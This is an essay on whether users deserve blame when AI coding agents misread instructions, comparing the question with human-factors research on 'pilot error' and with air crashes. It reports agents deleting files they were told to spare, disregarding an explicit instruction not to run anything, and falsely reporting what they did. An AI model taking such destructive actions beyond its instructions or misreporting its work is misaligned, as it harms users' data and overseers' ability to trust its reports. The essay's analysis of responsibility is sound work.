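# "You should have prompted better": blaming users when AI agents misread instructions

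## What an agent does with an instruction, and what it means to blame the user

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. The user gives it a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent searches files, runs commands or calls other companies' services until the task appears finished. Sometimes an agent deletes or changes things that nobody asked it to touch. People then often tell the user that she worded the prompt badly, or that her permission settings were too loose. These are the settings and credentials that determine which actions an agent can take and which need a person's approval first. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on what happens between the prompt and the damage.

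### From eight words to a deleted file

A programmer opens a coding agent in a project folder and types "clean up the old files in this project". The folder holds five files. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same five files and a similar request to test agents in *Overeager Coding Agents*. A README and a notes file belong to the project. A scratch file and a .DS_Store, which macOS creates automatically, are rubbish. The last file, .env.old, holds the only copy of the credentials for the live database.

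The model never receives the eight words alone. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness (the software around the model) assembles a long list of items and adds the user's message at the end. The items before it are OpenAI's standing instructions for the model, descriptions of the tools and the sandbox (the fenced-off area in which the agent's commands run), rules about when to ask the user's permission, and the name of the current folder. Each item has a rank, and the user's message ranks below some text that she has probably never read. Bolin calls the whole list "the prompt", although the user typed only the last item. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works similarly. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that the agent may follow a rule they did not write, such as adding a co-author line to a saved change,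 because the harness adds its own context.

The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the list, and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

For the clean-up, the first call is almost certainly a directory listing. The model then has five file names and has to decide what "old" means. It could mean files that nobody has changed for a year, files that nothing else in the project uses, or files that look like leftovers. "Clean up" could mean delete or archive, and "this project" may or may not include hidden files. The prompt doesn't specify any of this, and a literal reading makes things worse, since the only file with "old" in its name is .env.old, the one whose loss would do harm. Some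 agents write out a plan at this stage, which at least lets the user see their interpretation if she is looking.

Next, the agent reaches a command that deletes something, and the permission settings take effect. Claude Code has several modes. In Manual mode, the agent sends the user an approval request before every file edit and shell command. In Accept edits mode, it doesn't ask about edits or common commands such as moving a file. In Plan mode, it proposes changes without editing the source files. In Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic calls a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

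The default among these modes has changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the older default, which requested approval for every file write and shell command, as "purposefully conservative". By August 2026, Auto was the default, as Vorwerck wrote in *Running auto mode in production* (2026). The same programmer, typing the same eight words and changing no settings, would have been asked about the deletion under the older default. Under the newer one, she might not be asked unless the classifier stopped the command. The question might not have prevented the deletion, because it would have shown a command with a few file names, and she would have had to remember what .env.old contained.

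The agent's permissions depend on credentials as well as the modes. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from her own terminal, so if her machine has a key to the live database, the agent can use it.

When the model stops calling tools, it ends with a message such as "I removed the old files", which may not match what it did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected failures from users' posts on Reddit, and 10.3% of them were false reports of what the agent had done. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but according to Anthropic's guide, this does not work for databases, deployments and other remote systems.

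Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents the same request to tidy up these five files. Each agent interpreted the request differently and kept a different set of files, and three deleted .env.old.

### What the user leaves out

Users rarely list what is off limits, as Qu and colleagues observe, so the agent has to infer the limits from context. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) point out in *Implicit Intelligence* that when people talk to each other, they also rely on unstated constraints and expect listeners to work them out. The paper tests models on 205 scenarios in which the request looks simple and the agent can discover the hidden constraint by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them.

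Listing prohibitions in the prompt cannot close the gap, because the list would be endless for an agent that can run any command. The programmer would have to forbid deleting the credentials file, emptying it, uploading it, overwriting it with a blank template, and so on, and then do the same for every other file. She would also have to know what is in the folder, which is part of what she wanted the agent to find out.

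Users don't have to forbid actions one at a time, though. "Delete scratch.tmp and .DS_Store and touch nothing else" excludes everything else in a single clause, but a user who can name both files can delete them herself about as quickly. "Show me the list before you delete anything" takes less effort and doesn't require her to know what is in the folder. Someone who holds users responsible can fairly ask why she left it out.

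The vendors of these products expect people to use short instructions. Anthropic tells users in its guide, "You don't need perfect prompts", and says they need not specify which files to read or which commands to run. Mittal and colleagues say that anyone who delegates a task with a brief instruction unavoidably also delegates the choice of how to carry it out. Anthropic's advice does assume that users will start with a rough instruction, then watch the agent and correct it as it works. That suits code, which they can revise, much better than deletion, which may be hard to undo.

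### Underspecified or disregarded

An underspecified instruction leaves open something the agent must settle before acting. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) locates the gap in the operation (what to do), the object (what to do it to) or the scope (how broadly to do it). *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) sorts gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints, and separates ambiguous information from missing information. In one of its tasks, the full instruction is to give a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to give a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal identifies the file but not what to produce. Under this scheme, "old files" is ambiguous context, and an instruction that doesn't mention credentials is missing a constraint.

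*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) has a stricter definition, under which a request is underspecified when its wording and the available context together fail to determine a single intended sequence of actions. Taken literally, this covers nearly every request, since an agent can delete two files with one command or with two and no user minds which. The gaps that matter are those where the possible readings differ in a way the user would care about. But the definition is useful for thinking about blame because it makes clarity depend on the context as well as the wording. The programmer's request is clear enough in a folder with a README and a scratch file. If a colleague later saves .env.old there, the same request becomes dangerous, even though she has written it just as well as before.

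An agent that finds a gap in its instructions doesn't have to fill it silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research, sorts their responses to vague queries into asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed. In a research report, a stated assumption does little harm because the reader can correct it. But if an agent has already deleted a file such as .env.old, it doesn't help to say that it assumed the file was obsolete. Ji and colleagues, whose agents work on code repositories and servers, also count outright refusals and runs in which the agent stops after a plan or a dry run of the command.

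Now suppose the programmer had written "clean up the old files, but leave .env.old alone", and the agent deleted that file anyway. Here the agent disregarded a clear instruction. In both cases the agent misread the instruction, in the sense that it did something the user did not intend, and people call both bad prompting. When the instruction was underspecified, the user could at least have added the missing detail. When the agent disregarded a clear instruction, blaming her prompting can only mean that she should have repeated herself or used a safeguard outside the prompt, such as a setting that blocks deletion.

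It's hard to know how common each case is. Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 6,623 descriptions of failures in delegated work. Of these, 13.0% concerned an explicit instruction that the agent did not follow, compared with 7.5% for actions outside the scope of the task and 4.2% for consequential actions taken without asking. These figures can't safely be read as rates, because the posts give only the user's side, and a user who wrote "never do that" has a better story to post than one who forgot to. The researchers also showed failure scenarios to 73 experienced users, and found no correlation between how often the posts describe a kind of failure and how many of these users had met it. The posts do establish that disregarded instructions are a familiar complaint,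 so nobody can assume after an incident that the prompt must have left something out.

Some cases fall in between, such as when a long session outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. Suppose the programmer wrote "leave the .env files alone" at nine and asked for the clean-up at noon. To her, the agent ignored a clear instruction, but the text the model received at noon may not have contained it. One can argue that she should have used the separate file, or equally that a vendor whose harness drops a prohibition ought to warn her when that happens.

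### Four questions in one word

Suppose the credentials are gone, the company's service is down for a day, and a colleague says that the programmer is responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four things the colleague might mean.

He might mean that she caused the harm. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. This standard is easy to meet. Her prompt meets it, since the agent would have deleted nothing without the prompt, but so do the model's reading of "old", the settings that let the command through, and the decision to keep only one copy of the credentials.

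Blame requires more. On their account, a person deserves it only if she was a cause, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. Who must pay is a further question, with its own legal tests. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and resulting harm of the kind the duty covers. But the law sometimes makes a party pay without finding it careless. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, and a producer for a defective product.

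The remaining question is who should change something. This question is forward-looking and concerns what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a role. For any such duty, they ask whether it is clear, whether it fits the situation, whether the person can perform it in practice, and whether it conflicts with her other duties. The person who should act may be blameless. For example, if the easiest fix is a second copy of the credentials, whoever runs the backups should make one, whether or not the prompt was bad.

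An agent can cause an outcome, and it can have tasks. But Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot deserve blame or owe damages, because AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents. Blame and damages must fall on people or institutions.

"You should have prompted better" may be sound advice for next time. When used to blame the user, it moves from a cause that everyone accepts to a judgement of fault that still needs an argument. Human-factors researchers have long criticised the same move in accident reports that stop at "operator error". Blaming the user requires four premises: that the instruction or setting was deficient, that a better one would have prevented the harm, that the user could have known this, and that supplying it was her job.

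### The parties

The user is only one of five parties whose decisions shaped the clean-up.

| Party | Who it is | What it decides in the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| User | The programmer | The wording, and any change she makes to the settings |
| Employer | The company she works for | Which credentials she holds, company-wide settings, whether backups exist |
| Agent vendor | The company that supplies the harness | Standing instructions, tools, the default mode, what an approval request displays |
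| Model developer | The company that trained the model | The training behind the model's reading of "old" and its readiness to ask |
| Infrastructure provider | The company on whose systems the agent acts, such as a database host | Whether a deletion needs confirmation, how long deleted data stays recoverable |

One company often fills two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, makes both Claude Code and Claude, and describes them this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Other harnesses, such as OpenCode, run models from several developers. Huang and colleagues paired five models with four harnesses and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. A model developer therefore can't guarantee how its model will behave in another company's product.

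Infrastructure providers are easy to forget because the user may never deal with them during the task. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. If the clean-up reached a cloud database through such a tool, the last safeguard would be whatever the database host had built.

When an agent does something its user did not intend, how far can her wording or settings justify blaming her? If they justify it only partly or not at all, which other parties should answer for the harm, and which should change something?

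## Why human-factors research distrusts "pilot error" as an explanation

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, two psychologists at a US military laboratory in Ohio, analysed 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls. Their study helped to found human factors, the field that studies how people use machines and how to design machines to suit them. Until then, as Walsh (2022) explains in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, engineers usually dealt with accidents caused by broken or badly maintained equipment, while the people who selected and trained pilots dealt with accidents caused by pilots' errors. Nobody therefore had much reason to ask the engineers about a lever that worked perfectly but that pilots kept pulling by mistake.

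### What the 460 errors had in common

Fitts and Jones collected the accounts through interviews and written reports. They used the same methods for *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), a companion study of 270 mistakes in reading instruments. For that study, they asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make. They took every report anonymously and accepted only first-hand accounts.

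A postwar newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, broke down the errors in an Air Force study, very probably the one on controls, since the categories match. In half the errors the pilot operated the wrong control. Confusing the flap and landing-gear levers accounted for one in eight of all errors. In nearly a fifth the pilot moved the right control too far, not far enough or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth he forgot to do something. In the rest he moved a control the wrong way, moved it by accident or could not reach it. About one error in five involved a group of four engine handles. Pilots had to move these in a fixed order to increase power and in the reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had the handles arranged in that order.

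Fitts and Jones concluded nearly the opposite of the newspaper's headline, which blamed the pilots. Practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, told them that they sometimes made such errors, and the psychologists thought that better design and placement of the controls would reduce the errors substantially. If carelessness or poor training were the main explanation, careful and experienced pilots should make few of them. The companion study found the same spread across pilots for errors in reading instruments, and it found that these errors were concentrated on particular dials. Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet accounted for 36 of the 270 errors.

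Fitts (1947), in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, gives an example of how a layout can produce an error. On a flight from Newfoundland to Morocco, the flight engineer of a B-29 bomber shut down engine number four by mistake while trying to fix a fault in engine number one. He was new to the job and in a hurry. He also sat facing the tail, so engine number one was on his right while its control was on his left. An investigator who blamed inexperience would have been correct, but the next engineer would still have had the same seat and controls.

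These accounts can't show how often pilots made each error, because pilots chose which stories to tell and nobody counted the flights on which nothing went wrong. They show that every group of pilots made errors, but not that every group made them equally often. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, presents such surveys as a way to find problems for research and distinguishes them from controlled experiments. According to Walsh, he and Jones also started from the assumption that a great many accidents result directly from the design and placement of equipment, so their survey was not a neutral test of whether pilots or cockpits were at fault.

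An earlier repair by another psychologist is better evidence that design caused some of these errors. In 1943 the military asked Alphonse Chapanis to find out why the crews of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, writes that Chapanis immediately noticed that the two controls were side by side and in most cases were identical switches or nearly identical levers. Copilots of the C-47, a transport plane whose controls were not adjacent and worked differently, never made the mistake. The wartime fix was to put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control. Crews of the modified planes then stopped retracting their wheels on the runway.

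Roscoe relied largely on his own recollections and on letters, so "never" and "stopped" are probably slightly too strong. Walsh writes more cautiously that the fix virtually eliminated the confusion. Even so, the comparison resembles an experiment, because aircrew made the error in planes with one layout but not another, and they largely stopped making it when somebody changed the knobs.

On a quick reading, all four premises of the accusation are true of one of Chapanis's pilots who has just dropped his B-17 onto the runway: he moved the wrong lever, the right lever would have saved the aircraft, he knew which lever was which, and moving the right one was his job. Yet the accusation would have been a poor guide to preventing the next accident, which required adding a piece of rubber to the controls. So even a fair verdict on the person at the controls may not settle who should change something.

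Fitts wrote more generally that small design changes frequently improved operators' performance more than months of intensive training or careful selection did. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the original questions to driving and using computers, and found that people's errors with the controls of cars and of computers were very similar. The categories for reading instruments carried over less well.

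### Where the inquiry stops

Every accident has a long history of causes, and investigators have to stop tracing them somewhere. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1990 that they tend to stop at an event that is familiar as an explanation and for which they know a cure. A person's mistake fits both conditions well. Everyone knows that people make mistakes, and the usual cures (a reprimand, a reminder, more training) are cheap and don't require anyone to rebuild the machine.

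Explaining an accident as "pilot error" reflects what the human-factors researcher Sidney Dekker calls the "old view" of human error in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). In this view, the system was basically safe until an unreliable person spoiled it. Dekker wants investigators to treat an error as a symptom and to begin their inquiry when they find one. Medical-device standards similarly use the term "use error", which does not presume that the user is at fault.

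Wilson (2016), in *Inadvertent Errors*, writes that pilots' actions have historically accounted for most aircraft accidents, and that most of these were inadvertent errors arising from normal human limitations. If that's right, "pilot error" is an unsatisfying explanation because it fits most crashes about equally well. An airline can't use it to predict which of its aircraft, routes or procedures will produce the next crash, because pilots with the same limitations fly all of them.

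Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition to AI systems. They argue that many accidents happen when every component works as its designers intended, and that such accidents may have no single root cause, such as a broken part or an operator's error. They recall that the American car industry backed the view that crashes were isolated events caused by reckless drivers, until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) made vehicle design part of the debate. They worry that current AI safety practice shifts responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and the people who use the tools.

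One can push this objection too far. The designer of a bad lever may have a manager with a deadline, and the manager a customer with a budget, so an investigator who refuses to stop at the pilot can't simply stop at the designer and call that the real cause. Rasmussen's observation applies to both. "Pilot error" is a worse stopping point in Chapanis's case because the available fix lay one step further back, in the design. In another case the fix might be better training, and an inquiry that stopped there would have done its job.

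### Knowing how it ended

Investigators also know what happened, which the person at the controls did not. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how much this knowledge changes people's judgement of what was likely beforehand. In one experiment from *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, he gave 100 people a short passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to use the information in it to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Twenty people read only the passage. The other 80, in four groups of 20, also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, with a different outcome for each group.

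| Outcome | Average estimate from people who did not know the outcome | Average estimate from people who read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Whichever ending people read, they thought the passage had pointed towards it. They also gave more weight to the details that fitted their ending. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to predict the answers of people who did not know. Their estimates were still too high, so they could not simply set the knowledge aside when asked.

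This bears on the premise that the user could have known better. The name .env.old looks obviously risky after the clean-up in the last section, but beforehand it was one of five names in a folder the programmer thought of as clutter. A colleague who reads the folder listing after the credentials are gone will probably overestimate how easily she could have seen the risk.

Fischhoff's readers were judging a short text about an obscure war, and the bias raised their estimates by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points. Some dangers are still obvious in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that accidents are unforeseeable. It suggests that a judgement of foreseeability should be discounted when it comes from someone who knows the outcome, and that it would be better to ask somebody who has seen only what the user saw.

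Dekker and his fellow researcher David Woods have a related complaint about the words "should have". When investigators write that a crew should have noticed a warning or abandoned an approach, they describe events that did not take place. Those events may well have been better, but they don't explain why the crew did what they did. Dekker compares the accident to a tunnel. The investigator stands outside and sees both the bends and the exit, while the people inside saw only the stretch in front of them. Dekker assumes that their actions made sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention was, and thinks the investigator's job is to find out how.

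Statements about what would have happened are legitimate. Any claim that something caused an accident implies one, including the claim that the lever's design did. "If she had asked to see the list first, the file would have survived" may be true. The objection is to treating that sentence as an explanation of why a competent person did not ask. Without that explanation, nobody knows whether telling her to ask next time will work, or whether the next competent person will fail to ask for the same reason.

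### The person nearest the machine

Automation adds a further problem, because the person blamed may have controlled only part of what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a crash, which protects the technology's reputation.

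Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and gave much less weight to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

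Devitt (2022) applies the idea to soldiers who rely on AI systems to choose targets. Her conditions for fair blame largely match those of Porter and colleagues, but she says explicitly that people who lacked information or had false information are not blameworthy, unless their own actions kept them from finding out.

These conditions need checking case by case. Calling someone a moral crumple zone presupposes that she had little control, and a vendor can reply that its user had plenty, because she chose the task and the tool and could have stopped it. The concept gives a reason to examine who controlled what before assigning blame. Two crashes from the 1990s are useful examples. In both, the automation interpreted the crew's input in a way they did not intend, and investigators examined in detail what each party had contributed.

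### Strasbourg: two meanings of one number

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, flew into a mountain during its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft had begun its descent at the right place, but it descended at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of the roughly 800 the approach required.

On the A320, a pilot sets the descent by turning a knob until the right number appears in a small window. A button switches that number between an angle in degrees and a vertical speed in feet per minute. The window left out the last two digits of the vertical speed, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as -33, and a descent at 3.3 degrees appeared as -3.3.

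The leading hypothesis, which fits the arithmetic, is that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered it in the wrong mode. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet of ground in a minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so the aircraft would have lost roughly 820 feet per minute on the intended path. The autopilot followed its settings and flew a descent four times as steep.

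The French commission of inquiry never established this with certainty. In its 1993 final report, it judged it rather probable that the pilots had confused the modes or selected the wrong value. It considered a fault in the control panel highly unlikely but did not exclude it. The commission held that, whatever caused the steep descent, the crash was possible only because the crew failed to notice it. The aircraft was descending far too fast, with its nose abnormally low, and was gaining speed. The two pilots talked little and omitted several checks their manual required.

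The commission also considered factors beyond the pilots' actions. A late change of plan had suddenly increased their workload, during which they concentrated on lining up with the runway. The displays were adequate in normal conditions but gave too little warning to a crew who already misunderstood the situation. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground-proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew in time. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with all four digits, so that -3300 no longer resembled -3.3.

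Researchers call this kind of mistake a mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied such errors in airliner cockpits in the 1990s, argued that they become more likely as designers add modes and as the machine gives less feedback about which one is active. The mistake at Strasbourg didn't require either pilot to be confused about how steeply to descend because, on the leading hypothesis, the number was correct for the mode they thought the aircraft was in.

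The comparison with an AI agent only partly holds. An A320 pilot trains on the aircraft and holds a licence to fly it, and the manual explains what the number means in each mode, so "You should have checked the mode" is advice a pilot can follow. Someone using an AI agent has no manual that explains which files the model will count as "old".

### Cali: one letter, two beacons

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was approaching Cali, Colombia, at night. According to Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official investigation, the controller offered the crew a more direct approach to a different runway. They accepted, which saved time but left them high, close to the airport and with too little time to prepare.

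The new approach led over a radio beacon called Rozo, which the crew's printed chart identified by the letter R. One of the pilots entered R in the flight computer, but in its database R selected another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá and more than 100 nautical miles away. To select Rozo, he would have had to enter its full name. The two beacons also shared a radio frequency and a Morse identifier. The autopilot turned the aircraft east, towards Romeo and the mountains, while it continued to descend. By the time the crew realised they were off course and turned back, there was a ridge between them and the airport. The crash killed 159 people, and four survived.

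R was the right entry according to the chart but the wrong one according to the database, so the pilot's wording alone can't settle whether it was correct. The same is true of the programmer's request to clean up old files. But the pilot could have found out, because his navigation display would have shown the new course. He executed the change without verifying it or getting the other pilot's agreement, though American's procedures required both.

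Aeronautica Civil gave four probable causes, all concerning the crew: they planned and flew the approach badly, did not abandon it despite many cues, lost track of their position relative to the terrain and the beacons, and did not go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. It listed two problems with the computer only as contributing factors: its names did not match those on the charts, and it removed all the intermediate points from the display when a pilot selected a direct route.

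The investigators knew about the two meanings of R and described them in detail, but they still put the crew first on this list. That counts against the belief that careful investigation always explains away operator error.

### Seventy-five, seventeen and eight percent

In September 1997 a US federal judge, Stanley Marcus, ruled that the crew had committed wilful misconduct. This removed the cap that the international convention then in force placed on what an airline owed for a passenger's death. As CBS News reported in *Cali Crash Case Overturned*, a jury then only had to decide how much one victim's family should receive, and awarded $565,000. In 1999 an appeals court overturned the award because the jury, not the judge, should have decided fault.

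American and its insurers had paid about $300 million to victims and their families, and American wanted two suppliers, Jeppesen Sanderson and Honeywell, to bear part of it. Jeppesen had supplied the navigation data, and Honeywell had made the flight computer. American argued that Jeppesen had stored the Cali beacon in a different computer file from most beacons. The suppliers replied that a pilot could have retrieved it properly and that the crew had made the error. In 2000, after a nine-week trial, a federal jury in Miami found American 75 percent responsible, Jeppesen 17 percent and Honeywell 8 percent, as CBS News reported in *Jury*. FlightGlobal gave the same shares for the two suppliers. Out-Law, a legal news service, put Honeywell's share at 7 percent, but the three shares add up to 100 only if it is 8. If the percentages applied to the whole $300 million, the suppliers would owe $75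 million.

The jury assigned the 75 percent to American, the pilots' employer, for the pilots' actions and anything else it held against the airline, so the verdict gives no separate figure for the pilots' own fault. But the jury did reject the suppliers' argument that a defect no longer counts if a careful person could have worked around it. It accepted that the pilots could have done better and still found that the suppliers had produced a defective product.

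That may not generalise far. Juries do not publish their reasoning, and in 1991 another jury divided liability for a crash quite differently. Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, after the crew failed to set the flaps and an alarm that should have warned them did not sound. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Faults Pilots in Northwest Crash*, the airline argued that McDonnell Douglas had supplied faulty equipment, but the jury assigned the airline full liability and cleared the manufacturer.

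FlightGlobal also reports that many people believed an enhanced ground-proximity warning system, which the 757 lacked, could have prevented the Cali crash. Such a system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, so it would have worked no matter which beacon the crew had selected or who was to blame for the selection.

### Carelessness and the idea of a just culture

Defenders of individual responsibility reasonably object that if every error is a symptom of the system, then nobody is ever careless, and people who take no care are treated the same as people who take a great deal. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors prominent in the patient-safety movement, made this argument about hospitals in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). Their example was hand-washing, which many clinicians still neglected after hospitals had explained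 the rule and installed dispensers where staff needed them. They thought it was then right to penalise individuals who persistently failed to comply, for instance by suspending them from treating patients for a week.

They said a hospital has to teach the rule, make it practical to follow and check compliance fairly before it punishes anyone. Their argument allows blame only after the system has been fixed, so it would not have supported punishing Chapanis's pilots while the two levers were still identical.

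Aviation's answer to the same problem is called "just culture". A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Aviation takes this approach partly because staff who expect punishment for honest mistakes stop reporting them. Fitts and Jones could collect their accounts because pilots gave them anonymously.

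David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought the idea into American hospitals, separates three kinds of conduct. Human error is an inadvertent slip, and he recommends consoling the person and looking at the design. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person no longer notices or believes is justified. That person needs coaching, and whatever rewarded the shortcut needs to change. Reckless behaviour is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and only this calls for punishment, whether or not any harm results. James Reason, the British psychologist known for the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, also recommended a substitution test, which means considering whether another person with the same training would have acted differently in the same circumstances. If another person would probably have done the same, blaming this one achieves little.

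In the clean-up example, typing "clean up the old files in this project" without thinking of .env.old is an error. Approving a deletion without reading it, because the last 200 requests were harmless, is at-risk behaviour. The programmer is reckless if she knew that the folder held the only copy of the live credentials and that the agent might delete it, but let the agent run unsupervised because she couldn't be bothered to make another copy. She then deserves the blame even if the agent happens not to delete the file.

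Ordinary negligence is the difficult case. Devitt describes a reckless person as someone who can foresee the harm and does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent person as someone who does not consider the probable consequences at all. The European definition protects much ordinary negligence from punishment, although the careless person or her employer may still have to pay damages. Her insurer and her manager can therefore reach different conclusions about whether she was at fault.

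Dekker accepts that some conduct is unacceptable but doubts that any definition alone can identify it. Calling conduct "gross" or "reckless" is a judgement, usually made by people who already know the outcome, and it is as subject to hindsight bias as any other. In his book *Just Culture* (2007) he therefore asks who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. After the Cali crash, the two suppliers blamed the pilots and American Airlines blamed the suppliers, but neither side had the final say because a jury heard both arguments.

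## Who blames the user after an agent incident, and with what argument

When an AI agent deletes something, the argument over who is at fault usually takes place in a vendor's statement, a forum thread or the user's own blog post, where people can assign blame without hearing the other side.

People who blame the user mostly say that she worded the prompt poorly, gave the agent too many permissions or wasn't watching it. A few go further and say that she should never have given the job to an agent. *Hallucination as a User Error*, a July 2025 post on the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day, suggested that people would come to blame users for hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), saying they should have picked a better model, written a better prompt or not used a language model for the task. The post was about wrong answers, but people now make similar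 complaints about wrong actions. For example, when an agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS, many users on X blamed user error, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

### Vendors

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation, given by Thibault Sottiaux. The deletions happened most often when the user had turned on full access mode, Codex was running without its sandbox or automatic review, and the model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's personal folder. The model then deleted the personal folder, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

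This is a mild form of the permissions complaint. The user chose the first condition, but the other two are things the model did, so Sottiaux wasn't blaming the user for everything. His statement doesn't show how much the setting mattered, because he did not say how many people use full access mode without losing anything, or how many lost files with the protections on. Amazon more bluntly called an incident involving its own agent, Kiro, "user error" (Fortune, 2026).

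Adversa AI, a security company, lists nine public cases between June 2025 and July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data. It estimates that "the user turned off the guardrails" explains maybe half of them. Adversa benefits commercially if people believe built-in protections aren't enough, and nine cases are too few to give a reliable proportion. But even a few cases with the protections on are enough to show that blaming users for turning them off can't explain every incident. In one of the nine, the agent acknowledged an instruction not to run anything and then disregarded it.

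### "A major skill issue"

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He had asked it to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he had told the agent to make copies, repair and test those, and leave the originals alone.

Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last one involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but points to another location on the computer, and these pointed to the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the junctions, the deletion followed them to those files. It removed around 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were supposed to be deleted. It also wrecked the store where Git, his version-tracking program, kept the contents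 of his files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover the files' contents.

The post drew more than 1,400 responses in five days. Reddit's summary bot described the consensus as a "classic FAFO situation and a major skill issue". FAFO is slang for asking for trouble and getting it, and "skill issue" is a video game taunt for players who blame the game when they lose. A bot's summary is poor evidence of what the commenters thought, but TechRadar also describes commenters telling the developer he should have kept a copy of the project on a remote service such as GitHub. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that he admitted he had not been using GitHub properly.

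The commenters were right that a backup would have made the deletion a nuisance instead of a disaster. But their complaint has nothing to do with the user's wording, which had made clear what he wanted and what was off limits. Not having a backup was a real fault and explains why he couldn't recover the files, but it doesn't explain why the agent misread his instructions and deleted them.

In *That's a Skill Issue*, the designer Jim Nielsen objects to AI enthusiasts saying "skill issue" when a model doesn't do what someone expected. He argues that they treat the technology as fixed and expect the user to adapt, whereas designers who watch a person misuse their product conclude that the skill issue is their own. As an example, he describes repeatedly misusing a programmer's tool. When he apologised, the programmer asked whether the tool matched what a user would expect.

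I'd expect an enthusiast to reply that for the user the technology really is fixed.

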